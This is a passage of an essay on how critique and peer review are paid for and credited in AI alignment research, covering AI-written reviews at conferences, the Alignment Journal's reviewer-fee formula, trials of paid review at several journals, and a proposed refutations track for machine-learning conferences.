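titotal's own case fits the argument fairly well. The main reason titotal gives for writing is that it is fun, and debunking an extravagant claim about superintelligent AI is more fun than a worthier but duller subject. The articles had earned nothing, and the work had at times been unpleasant and bad for titotal's mental health. Nor does care bring much attention. A hostile magazine article by the philosopher Leif Wenar set off a long discussion and several replies on the forum, while a peer-reviewed paper by David Thorstad, which argued politely against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself, got modest upvotes and a few comments. That is only one comparison, and the two pieces had different subjects, but a critic who noticed it would learn that rudeness pays better.

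One commenter doubted that motivation explains so much, arguing that the best work on both sides comes from people who care about the truth and that paying a hostile critic would not make them careful. Much of the early writing on the dangers of AI had also lost its writers money and standing. Another commenter answered that strong motivation may be necessary for careful work but not sufficient. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough for titotal's main point, because a side with fewer motivated people will still produce a smaller amount of good work.

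The argument applies best to outsiders who reject the field's premises. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone has good reason to want mistakes in alignment research found, but the same belief makes their own project look urgent and therefore harder to set aside to check somebody else's. titotal adds that critics from inside a movement share most of its assumptions, which can leave it listening only to people who are wrong in similar ways. titotal mentions paying people with no prior stake as one remedy. The Forecasting Research Institute hired successful forecasters, whatever their views on AI, to study the risk of extinction and discuss it with people who were worried. The forecasters ended with much lower estimates than the worried group. Most of them would probably never have examined the arguments unpaid, though their lower estimates don't show that they were right.

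### What AI reviewers change

Aczel and colleagues compared reviewing to live classical music, which takes as many hours of work as it always has and so grows more expensive relative to things that machines make cheaper. In 2021 they thought peer review would be hard to automate. Four years later AAAI, a large conference, gave an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, for less than $1 per paper.

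The system described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system finished all the reviews in under a day. They contained no scores, were labelled as AI-written, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews.

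The team then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points nobody had considered. The AI reviews did worse on three of the nine criteria. They focused more on minor issues, contained more technical errors and gave slightly more unhelpful advice. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

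These are opinions from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors also supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so if authors judge more harshly than committee members, the overall comparison favors the AI. This can't fully explain the AI's higher ratings, because authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than the committee did. For a more direct test, the team used a language model to plant errors in 120 accepted papers, producing 783 altered versions. The full system's detection rate was 21 percentage points higher than that of a language model with a single prompt. However, planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and the detection rate doesn't account for false alarms.

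At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues tested AI feedback on peer reviews. They randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were to get feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review assigned to feedback, the system could privately suggest making a vague complaint specific, looking at a passage that might answer a question, or rephrasing something rude. It was not meant to raise new objections, and reviewers could ignore it. There were 22,467 reviews assigned to feedback and 22,364 in the control group. Each review took about a minute to process and cost around 50 cents.

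Of the 18,946 reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had drawn those cases from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions, so that rate does not represent typical reviews. Across the whole feedback group, reviews grew by only about 14 words more than in the control group. Authors' rebuttals were 6% longer, and the acceptance rate did not change significantly (32.3% against 30.8%). Some reviews became more useful to authors, but the trial did not test whether reviewers found more real errors, and following the suggestions meant more work for them.

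Human time remains the main input in other uses of AI too. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT helped reviewers summarise papers and phrase their judgements but did not save them time overall, because they had to check what it wrote.

The Alignment Journal's founders expect the savings to come mainly from errors that an expert can confirm quickly. Their examples include mathematical mistakes, unreliable inferences and neglected standard counterarguments, as long as someone can quote a paragraph or two and point out what is wrong. They rate current models lower on questions that require understanding a whole long document. This fits the free-text comments in the AAAI survey, where the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty and significance poorly. For alignment, this probably means more help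 with proofs and experiments than with conceptual arguments, where a critic must often decide whether a premise is plausible.

Specialised services now sell such reports. One, Refine, charges at least $30 and takes up to half an hour. The founders had found no independent, systematic comparison of these services with one another or with human reviewers, and were unsure whether any of them did better than an ordinary chatbot given a good prompt. General-purpose models are far cheaper. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports 23,652 AI reviews for about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each, though the experimenters asked some of the models only for a rating.

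At prices this low, a report could be worth buying for just one of the 200 readers. Half an hour is worth about $35 at Aczel and colleagues' American wage, so a $30 report that saved a reader that half hour would pay for itself with a single reader, whereas a $1,400 critique needs at least forty. The readers would then be in Diekmann's game. Because the report would cost only slightly less than the time it saved each reader is worth, his formula gives an 87% chance that nobody would buy it. At $1, the chance falls to about 3%. But a reader also has to work out which of the report's objections are correct. If all 200 run their own report and spend half an hour checking it, they use up the 100 hours that a critique was supposed to save. One person could check the objections and publish the result for everyone, but that person would again be working mostly for other people's benefit.

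A second AI review also adds less than a second human one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, about seven times as much as pairs of humans. Yet AI reviewers can disagree widely about how good a paper is, so an author who can choose the reviewer can pick a generous one. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* compared six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. Three rated nearly every paper a weak accept or better and gave average ratings between 7.7 and 8.4, while Google's Argon model averaged 6.6.

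AI might also shorten the argument that follows a critique. The Alignment Journal's founders describe a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) in which the reviewer and author each try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. The proposal assumes that following an argument between two informed people is easier than writing an expert review. The main evidence is an experiment on a single paper that ICLR had rejected. The founders find the idea promising for factual disputes but less so for disputes about importance.

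Meanwhile, the number of papers to check is growing. AAAI received over 30,000 submissions for 2026, double the previous year's total, and needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly triple the previous number. Submissions to ICLR rose by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. These figures don't show how much of the growth is due to AI, but if the number of papers doubles, reviewers must halve the time they spend on each to keep their total hours the same.

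Some venues now invite papers written by AI systems. *Mirror*, a journal of AI interpretability, publishes only research that language models have planned, carried out and written up. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a platform for papers by both humans and AI, where AI reviews took about 10.3 hours on average. The AI reviewers' scores correlated moderately with human experts' decisions (0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and AI-written papers scored lower than human ones. Revised papers generally scored higher than first versions, perhaps because authors fixed real faults, or perhaps only because they learned what the AI reviewers liked, which was also a worry among respondents to the AAAI survey.

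At $30 a report, the Alignment Journal could not afford to screen a flood of poor or malicious submissions, so its founders plan a cheaper first check. If their screening tools prove accurate, they may also return flagged papers automatically. Authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any valid problems. This would shift some of the checking from editors and reviewers to authors, which the founders think is fair only if the flagged problems are consistently real, significant and the authors' responsibility.

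## Paying reviewers for their time

Readers who would all benefit from a critique can't easily pool their money to commission one, but a donor or a journal can pay for it. If a $1,400 critique saves 200 readers half an hour each, the time saved is worth about $6,900, so paying the critic in full would be a good use of a donor's money.

Paying reviewers for careful work is difficult because careful work is hard to verify. An editor can easily see whether someone agreed to review a paper and when the report arrived. It is much harder to tell whether the reviewer checked the proof, unless the editor checks it too.

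### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is the field's most ambitious attempt to pay for review. It grew out of the ILIAD conferences, whose organisers said in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that they might start a permanent journal if the proceedings went well. Managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run its operations, and a senior board of eight makes the scholarly decisions. The board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at MIT, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. Seven advisers, including the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, comment on strategy but do not normally handle papers.

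Philanthropists pay for all this. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, covered the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added more. Principles of Intelligence, which also houses ILIAD, is the journal's legal home until the journal can become an independent non-profit.

When the founders announced the journal, they expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They later invited selected papers, and planned to accept submissions from everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that submissions were open, as planned. The journal's website then listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Anyone can nominate themselves for one of the empty places, and an editor decides whether they know enough to review the paper.

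The website promises to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reports, but gives no amounts. The founders had proposed amounts in April as a starting point and said they would change or drop the scheme if it had bad effects, so actual payments may differ.

Even if the scheme works, it will cover only part of the field. The journal's scope is theorems, formal frameworks, precise conceptual arguments and experiments that bear on them. It normally declines papers that only introduce a benchmark, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model's internals without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. It does invite refutations of published results and counterexamples to claimed guarantees, so someone who finds a serious mistake in an alignment theorem could publish the critique as a separate paper, and other people would earn fees for checking it.

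### What a review would earn

Under the April proposal, a reviewer earns a base fee of $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices. An "excellent" review doubles the base fee. The reviewer gets another $100 for each week by which the report beats a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract, a short public assessment that appears with an accepted paper. In symbols, the payment in dollars is

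*P* = *m*(100 + 20*n*) + 100*w* + 300*a*

where *n* is the number of pages, *w* is the number of weeks early, *m* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and *a* is 1 if the reviewer writes the abstract and 0 if not.

The founders worked out two cases, both for a 20-page paper with a base fee of $500. An ordinary review that arrives within three weeks is one week early, so it earns 500 + 100 = $600. An excellent review that arrives within two weeks, from the person who also writes the abstract, earns 2 × 500 + 200 + 300 = $1,500. The second case shows that excellence doubles only the base fee and not the bonuses. The same formula gives these payments for other lengths:

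| Pages | Ordinary review, on time | Excellent review, on time | Excellent, two weeks early, with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $300 | $600 | $1,100 |
| 20 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 40 | $900 | $1,800 | $2,300 |

At the American academic wage that Aczel and colleagues used, $600 pays for nearly nine hours, slightly more than academic referees usually say they spend on a review. The $1,500 pays for almost 22 hours, though part of that fee is for the abstract. These amounts are meaningful pay for a postdoctoral researcher or an independent researcher on a grant, but closer to a token payment for senior staff at frontier labs, who earn far more per hour.

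The proposal rewards care more than speed, at least for papers of ordinary length. Suppose a reviewer has finished an adequate report on a 20-page paper and is considering spending another week checking a difficult proof. The delay would cost $100, while an excellent grade would add $500. Ignoring the extra work, the reviewer gains on average by waiting if doing so raises the chance of that grade by more than 20 percentage points. For a ten-page paper the grade adds only $300, so the chance would have to rise by more than 33 points. This assumes that the editor can recognize the extra care, but if the proof turns out to be correct, the report may look much the same as before.

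Longer papers cost more to review, which gives an editor on a budget a reason to prefer short ones. The founders do not mind this, because they think editors who get free reviews tend to waste them on long papers that add little. They would cap the page count in unusual cases. They expect to pay reviewers about $3,000 per paper. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so review would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

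They had already tried a simpler scheme at ODYSSEY, the 2025 ILIAD conference in Berkeley. Its proceedings offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the reviewer abstract, with no adjustment for length or speed. Papers had an average of 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, so the total cost with the abstract was about $850 per paper. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the organisers planned to pay for both positive and negative reviews, and for useful unsolicited ones.

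An average of $300 implies that about half of the paid reviews counted as excellent, although the organisers originally meant the higher rate for "unusually excellent" reviews. Perhaps the reviewers were very good, or perhaps editors find it awkward to tell a colleague that a review was merely useful. If half of reviews earn the higher rate, it still gives reviewers some reason to work harder, but less than the formula suggests.

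ODYSSEY's organisers also noticed that the first reports arrived promptly but that reviewers were slow to answer the authors' replies. They wondered whether payment should depend on the whole exchange, which is sensible because a critic's later replies often decide whether an objection stands. But the first reports were due before a conference and the replies came after it, so the deadline may explain the difference as well as the money does. When the organisers described this, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, and they had no unpaid group for comparison. ILIAD's slow first issue can't serve as that comparison, because the organisers blamed the delay partly on their own inexperience.

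### Evaluations that no author requested

Journals review what authors submit, which is not necessarily the research that most needs checking. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, mainly in economics, policy and other social sciences. It publishes their evaluations and ratings, along with a summary by the person who managed the process and a response from the authors.

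To choose what to evaluate, the organisation keeps a public list, The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation*, which scores papers from 0 to 100. The score estimates how much an evaluation would be worth, not how good the paper is. It takes into account how far decisions depend on the paper, what an evaluation would add, its timing and its likely influence. AI models supply some scores and people supply others, and visitors can hide the existing scores until they have given their own. The tool is at an early stage, and staff make the final choice. The scores are a direct attempt to estimate how much readers would gain from a critique, which alignment researchers have so far mostly argued about.

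The Unjournal's subjects include forecasting, AI governance and catastrophic risks, but its stated focus leaves out most technical alignment research. Its founder, David Reinstein, also co-wrote the Alignment Journal's launch post. In the online discussion of the new journal, he recalled informal complaints that researchers who promote AI's capabilities selectively report their successes, and that safety researchers pick out the most alarming failures. If these complaints are fair, an evaluator hired by neither side would be useful, and would need to examine how researchers chose their examples as well as the examples themselves.

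### Trials at other journals

Nobody has run a controlled trial of paid review in alignment research, and such trials are rare in other fields too. NeuroDojo (2025), a scientist's blog, discussed a new trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine* and mentioned only one earlier test.

The most informative test is still the one Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor published in 2014. They randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. The first had the usual six weeks to write a report, and the second had four. The third also had four weeks but would receive $100 for meeting the deadline. The fourth had six weeks but learned that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

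The shorter deadline by itself cut the median time by about 12 days, and the $100 payment cut it by about eight more. Publicity had a smaller effect, though it worked best on tenured professors, who cared less about the money. None of the changes much affected how many people agreed to review or the quality of their reports. An editor who only wanted faster reviews could therefore get more than half of the improvement for free by setting a shorter deadline.

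An older comparison by Thompson and colleagues, described in *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, also found that review was faster when reviewers were paid. The median time to a first response was 70 days with payment and 90 days without it. The difference was larger for long delays, with 16% of unpaid responses taking more than six months, compared with 1% of paid ones. Thompson and colleagues could not compare the quality of the reports.

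At *Critical Care Medicine*, Cotton and colleagues (2025) sent 715 review invitations, offering $250 per review during some periods and nothing during others. About 53% of people accepted when offered money and 48% when not, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of invitations that led to a completed review was about 50% with payment and 42% without. Paid reviews arrived roughly a day sooner, and the researchers found no difference in quality.

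The results were much stronger at *Biology Open*, which belongs to a non-profit publisher. *Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) describes a pilot from July to December 2024 in which all 20 papers assigned to two of the journal's ten academic editors went to reviewers who had signed contracts in advance. Some reviewers earned a fee for each paper, and others received a retainer for reviewing up to three papers a quarter. Every paper had a first decision within seven working days, and the average was 4.6. According to an outside assessment on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, the journal rejected paid and unpaid papers at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring about standards.

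The fee-per-paper version did better than the retainer. From April 2025 the journal extended it to every direct submission for which it had a suitable reviewer, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. Wilson (2026), published in *ECR Asks* alongside an interview with the journal's editor-in-chief, Daniel Gorelick, reports that the average time to a first decision was 5.5 working days, compared with 37.7 under the ordinary process. Paid reviewers accepted 67% of invitations, compared with 23% for unpaid reviewers, and 98% of them completed their reviews. Wilson gives the completion rate for unpaid reviewers as 87%, but Gorelick put it at "60-something".

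The £220 fee should not be credited with all of this, because the scheme changed the deadline and the reviewers as well as the pay. According to The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review*, reviewers who apply to join the pool agree to answer an invitation within one working day and deliver the report within four more. They need a PhD and preferably five years' experience after it. They had also volunteered to be on call, whereas the reviewers they were compared with received an unexpected email. The papers may differ too, because those for which the journal had no suitable paid reviewer went through the ordinary process, and reviewers for such papers are probably hard to find by any method.

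Payment had a small effect at *Critical Care Medicine*, where the invitations were much the same apart from the money. Most of the difference at *Biology Open* probably comes from its standing pool of reviewers who agreed in advance to work quickly, though the journal might not have been able to recruit them without a fee. This is fairly encouraging for an alignment journal, since the field is small enough for an editor to know most of the likely reviewers and ask them at the start of the year how many papers they would take.

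### Speed and thoroughness

None of these trials shows that payment makes reviewers find more mistakes. The best result in any of them was that review quality did not fall. At *Biology Open*, the academic editors judged quality, and they presumably knew which reviewers the journal was paying. Gorelick told Wilson that he thought the paid reviews were better but that he and his colleagues had not yet done the statistics.

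The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure one part of a job but not another, paying for the first draws effort away from the second. Lateness is easy to measure, so a bonus for speed could leave an editor with prompt reports from people who skipped the hard sections. Chetty and colleagues' referees don't seem to have done this, but $100 is a modest incentive, and most referees can probably finish a report sooner by starting it sooner. A deadline of four working days would be riskier in alignment, where a reviewer may need to think for a week about whether a premise is plausible.

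To deal with the problem, the editors of *Biology Open* grade each report against a written rubric and pay only for those that score well. Reviewers whose reports are adequate but could be better get an email explaining what to improve next time. Those whose reports are poor get no money and no further invitations. Gorelick said he knew of no other journal that did this, but the idea of conditional payment has spread. Since April 2026, referees have been able to earn $250 under the Journal of Finance's *JF Referee Honorarium & Credit Policy Updates* if the editor certifies that a report was on time and of high quality.

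Grading works only as far as the grader can recognise a good review. An editor can see that a report is specific and civil and covers the whole paper, but can't see that it missed a fatal error unless somebody knows about the error. A better trial would plant known mistakes in manuscripts, as the AAAI team did when testing its AI reviewer, and count how many the paid and unpaid reviewers caught. The Alignment Journal could do this cheaply with a few consenting authors. It would also need to pay some reviewers only a flat fee, to tell whether the bonus for excellence had made anyone more careful.

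### Crowding out

Psychologists and economists have long suspected that paying people for something can make them less willing to do it for its own sake, an effect they call crowding out. A referee who thinks of an unpaid review as a service to colleagues may think of a paid one as a job, and perhaps a badly paid one. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that students offered a tiny sum for each correct answer in a test did worse than students offered nothing, while those offered more did better. Gorelick made a similar point about reviewing when he told Wilson that a bottle of wine or $20 would not change anybody's behaviour, and that he had wanted to pay even more than £220.

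In 2013, Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues found evidence of crowding out in a laboratory game designed to resemble peer review. Some players decided how far to trust others with their money, relying on ratings from players acting as referees. When the referees received material rewards, their ratings became less useful. The researchers concluded that editors should be extremely careful about offering such rewards.

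The experiment with real referees, however, suggests that payment doesn't crowd out their sense of duty. If the $100 had weakened it, the paid referees should have become slower than the others once Chetty and colleagues stopped paying, but they didn't. Nor did they take longer over reviews for other journals that paid nothing. *Critical Care Medicine* also got more completed reviews when it paid, whereas crowding out would have led to fewer.

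On this evidence, I would not expect crowding out to stop people from accepting or finishing paid reviews. It could still lower the quality of the reviews, but the main evidence on this is the laboratory game, whose players were not judging research.

The fees proposed for alignment are also several times larger than those in the trials. Somebody who has earned $1,000 for a careful review may be less willing to write the next one for free as a comment on LessWrong. The trial at the *Journal of Public Economics* can't show whether this happens, because $100 for punctuality is unlikely to change anyone's idea of what a review is worth. The Alignment Journal's founders could check whether their paid reviewers comment less on the forums than they did before.

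### Who grades the reviews and who can take the money

For a 20-page paper, $500 of the reviewer's pay depends on the editor's opinion of the review. In a small field, the reviewer may well be the editor's friend, former student or future employer. The founders list favouritism among the risks, along with reviewers who resent their grades or suspect that the journal pays more for praise. They also worry that other academics will see the fees as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.

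The options considered include letting authors and fellow reviewers help judge the quality of reviews, and dividing a fixed sum among reviewers according to what the others think of each report. Authors seem the worst judges, since they have an obvious reason to mark down a harsh but correct review. Fellow reviewers have read the same paper and can tell whether an objection is good, though two friends could still reward each other. Having someone grade the reports without seeing the reviewers' names would help.

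As another safeguard, *Biology Open* publishes the reviews of the papers it accepts, so outsiders can see what the journal paid for. The Alignment Journal plans to keep the discussion confidential but publish aggregate data about its process. If the data included the share of reviews each editor graded excellent, a very generous editor would at least stand out.

Some of the best reviewers can't accept payment. The founders mention people who work for government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories, and foreign graduate students whose visas restrict paid work. This matters more in alignment than in most fields, because the institute employs many of the people who could review the papers. Paying for a student's travel instead usually doesn't help, since American tax and visa rules generally treat travel money given in return for work as pay.

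The journal will let reviewers direct their fee to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive than cash. It will probably still motivate some reviewers, since many people in the field already give to charity. But the scheme will work best on independent researchers and academics who are free to accept the cash, and editors may rely on them too heavily. Editors who want a government expert's opinion will still have to ask for it as a favor.

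### Who pays in the long run

At $3,000 a paper, a journal that reviewed 100 papers a year would spend $300,000 on reviewers, plus the cost of running the scheme. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) reports that *Biology Open*'s pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000, of which only £16,820, about a third, went to the reviewers. Lawyers charged £5,815 for the contracts, and most of the rest went on staff and software. The total comes to at least £2,500 for each of the 20 papers. Some of the administrative costs won't recur, and a journal that handled more papers would spend less per paper on the others.

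Most journals that paid reviewers would have to recover the money from somebody. *When peer review drags on*, an article about early-career researchers, warns that payment may push up publication fees, which would hurt authors with little funding. It also considers the gains in speed marginal, which is fair for *Critical Care Medicine* but not for *Biology Open*. NeuroDojo objects that such arguments assume either that publishers are non-profits or that their profits can't be reduced. This is a good answer for large commercial publishers, but it doesn't help the Alignment Journal, which has no profits and plans to charge neither authors nor readers.

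Reinstein saw some potential in charging authors a submission fee to pay referees. The fee might also discourage careless submissions, but it would break the journal's promise to authors and burden independent researchers most. *Paying reviewers and regulating the number of papers* (Seghier, 2025) pairs payment with limits on how much people publish, which would lower the total cost by reducing the number of papers to review.

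For now, the journal depends on donors. That may be right for a public good, but donors can lose interest, and some have their own agendas. When a reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered support, one of the founders replied that the risk of bias, or the appearance of it, would probably outweigh the benefit of the money. He was more open to personal donations from people who work at those companies. He also expected that the journal would attract plenty of funders if it succeeded and wouldn't need them if it failed.

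Cheaper AI reviews may change the case for paying human reviewers before donors do. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tested AI against well-paid reviewers. The two run rapidPeer, a service at Harvard that buys reviews of draft papers before journal submission. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, they took 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, and had a Claude model write a competing review for each. A second AI model preferred the AI's review every time. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI's review in 87% of their judgements.

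Ten pairs is a small sample, and a judge who compares two reports may prefer the longer or better organised one without knowing which objections are correct. Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where editors rated the AI's reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews were the AI's. King and Worthington also warn that AI reviewers may push papers towards conventional ideas. That would be a particular problem for a journal founded to publish work considered strange at other venues.

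The Alignment Journal's founders plan to give reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions. If AI reports keep improving, the journal might do better to provide the AI report first and pay reviewers mainly to determine which of its objections are right. The journal would then need to change its fees, because a per-page rate makes little sense for a reviewer who spends ten hours on one disputed step.

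## The low status of review work and proposals to give it credit

A fee compensates reviewers for their time but does little for their next job application. A researcher who spends three months on a new method can list a paper, while one who spends three months discovering that an existing method doesn't work may have only a blog post to show for it. Junior researchers on short contracts can rarely take that risk.

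Alignment employers, fellowships and funders have said little in public about how they weigh critique. Many of them recruit from machine learning, where applicants usually show their ability through papers with new results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge invites people to re-test published work. Such studies propose no new design, beat no record and introduce no dataset, and the challenge's organisers concede in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that novelty, the field's usual measure, does not reward them.

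*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. One team announced a new optimiser that seemed to beat the standard one, but another researcher discovered that the team had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher said publicly that the field would not value a paper about this, and documented the finding only on Twitter.

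Universities offer little more encouragement. David Crotty, a scientific publisher, wrote in 2018 on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that he had yet to see a funder or university declare reviewing an important criterion for jobs or money. He expected any credit for it to be a tiny fraction of what people get for their own research or teaching. Committees already struggle to read applicants' papers, and he doubted they would also read the applicants' reviews. A few readers replied with exceptions. One worked in a Canadian humanities department that awards points for reviewing and other activities, then uses the total to set pay rises.

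Critics can still do well if they break something important. Nicholas Carlini became one of the best-known researchers in machine-learning security largely by defeating other researchers' published defences, and Anthropic hired him in 2025. One paper he criticised, which won an award at the ICML conference in 2022, claimed that a technique for condensing datasets also protected privacy. Carlini and two colleagues argued that it did so no better than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the conclusion. An employer can judge the critic's ability from that critique.

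A confidential review earns its writer little credit. The authors usually don't know who wrote it, and apart from them, only the editor and the other reviewers see it. A referee can list the conference on a CV, and services such as Publons can confirm how many reviews somebody has written, but neither shows an employer whether the reports were careful. An editor may invite a good referee onto an editorial board or praise them in a reference, which helps most in a field small enough for employers to know the editors. Employers are less likely to know them in machine learning, whose largest conference, NeurIPS, had 21,575 valid submissions in 2025.

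### How often people cite critiques

Critics who publish under their own names can at least point to the result, and employers often judge published work by its citations. The best-known study of how often critiques are cited comes from fisheries science. In 2011, Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn examined seven prominent papers and their 24 rebuttals. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, the papers had 2,982 citations and the rebuttals had 323, or about 426 per paper and 13 per rebuttal. The originals averaged 17 times more citations per year. One of them, from 2006, projected that the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048. The rebuttals had virtually no effect on how often people cited it, and by January 2013 it had 799 citations.

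The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) pointed out that all seven papers appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. Papers there attract many citations whether or not they are right. For a critic's career, it is more useful to compare a critique's citations with those of whatever else the critic could have written in the same time. Journal critiques are often a few hundred words long, so 13 citations is a decent result for one, but it would be a poor result for three months of experiments.

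Later studies looked at failed replications, which take much more work. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported in 2021 that papers in psychology, economics and general science journals that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and that the gap did not change after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure. In 2022, Paul von Hippel followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replication results appeared in 2015. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced citations by 5% to 9% on average, which could have been chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication. These replications came out together in one large project, so a critic who publishes a separate paper might get more attention.

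Machine learning has no comparable study, but Schaeffer and colleagues give one example relevant to AI safety. An influential 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation for why tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. A peer-reviewed critique of it in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations.

Low citation counts make critique look unimportant to employers who judge work by citations. They also suggest that many people who use a flawed result never hear about the flaw. Better credit for critics would help with this second problem only if it also made critiques easier to find.

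### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same prestige as their other tracks. Conferences generally have no editors who can attach a correction to a published paper or retract it, so only its authors can correct a mistake. The main tracks do sometimes accept critiques, and one that questioned years of claimed progress in reinforcement learning won an award. But reviewers tend to find a critique dull if they don't care about the paper it criticises, and they may oppose the critique if they are connected with that paper.

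Under the proposal, reviewers would judge submissions on four criteria. The critique must be correct and rigorous, with evidence that reviewers can check. It must address something substantive, such as a central claim or a core method, so a complaint only about attribution or minor details would fail. It must be constructive and discuss the research without attacking the researchers. It must also be significant, which depends on how influential the criticized work is and how much the critique changes what the field believes. The track would link each accepted critique to the work it criticizes, and that work's authors could take part in the review. Anonymous submission might be impractical because the evidence may include public exchanges between the critics and the authors.

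The proposal uses "critiques" as well as "refutations" because some results are reproducible but misleading. For example, several papers had predicted that AI models would quickly degrade if developers trained each generation on the previous one's output. Critics replied that the experiments in these papers discarded all older data at each step, and that models trained on a realistic mixture of old and new data degraded little or not at all. Some of those critics also wrote the proposal. They know how hard such work is to publish, and they would benefit if it became more prestigious.

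As a sample submission, they offer *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), which critiques *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024). Nguyen worked at Apart Research, an AI safety group, though the paper isn't about safety. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a rule called min-p, which sets the cut-off for unlikely candidates in proportion to the probability of the most likely one. They claimed it made text both better and more varied than other methods did. Their paper had the 18th highest score of all submissions to ICLR 2025 and earned a talk at the conference.

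The critique began when a Stanford doctoral student tried to improve on min-p. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post, also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, that after three months the student felt all the methods were about equally good and that he could make any of them look best by choosing which results to show.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch then went through the paper's evidence and found that it left out a third of the scores from human judges, all of them for one rival method. The authors had also claimed that min-p scored higher "across all settings" based on a single test that pooled the settings. The critics made 12 separate comparisons, using only the settings meant to produce varied text because the authors had called the others experimental. Min-p was significantly better in five of the 12, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. These results undermine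 the claim that min-p was consistently better, but with 53 judges and a strict correction, they don't prove that the methods are equally good.

The critics also compared the methods on maths problems, trying the same number of settings for each. They repeated the comparison because the authors pointed out that the first run used a prompt format intended only for Llama models. The two runs took about 6,000 hours on A100 chips, equivalent to one chip running for more than eight months. In the second run, min-p did better on two of 12 models, and the critics kept their overall conclusion.

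The original authors responded by adding the missing scores, running a new study with human judges and removing a claim that software projects with 1.1 million GitHub stars had adopted min-p. The critics said that the text still presented min-p as the better method and that the new study didn't support this either.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit their track might attract petty or hostile submissions, and that groups might run campaigns against well-known authors. They hope strict criteria and a right of reply would prevent this. Refutations can also be wrong. One group announced that a defence against adversarial examples was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. The proposal therefore allows several rounds of discussion between the critics, the reviewers and the criticised authors.

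Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in NeurIPS's position paper track in 2025, but no major conference appears to have opened a track called "Refutations and Critiques". Li (2025) took up the idea for statistics in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, after finding serious errors in the proofs of two published papers, and suggested that arXiv could host the track.

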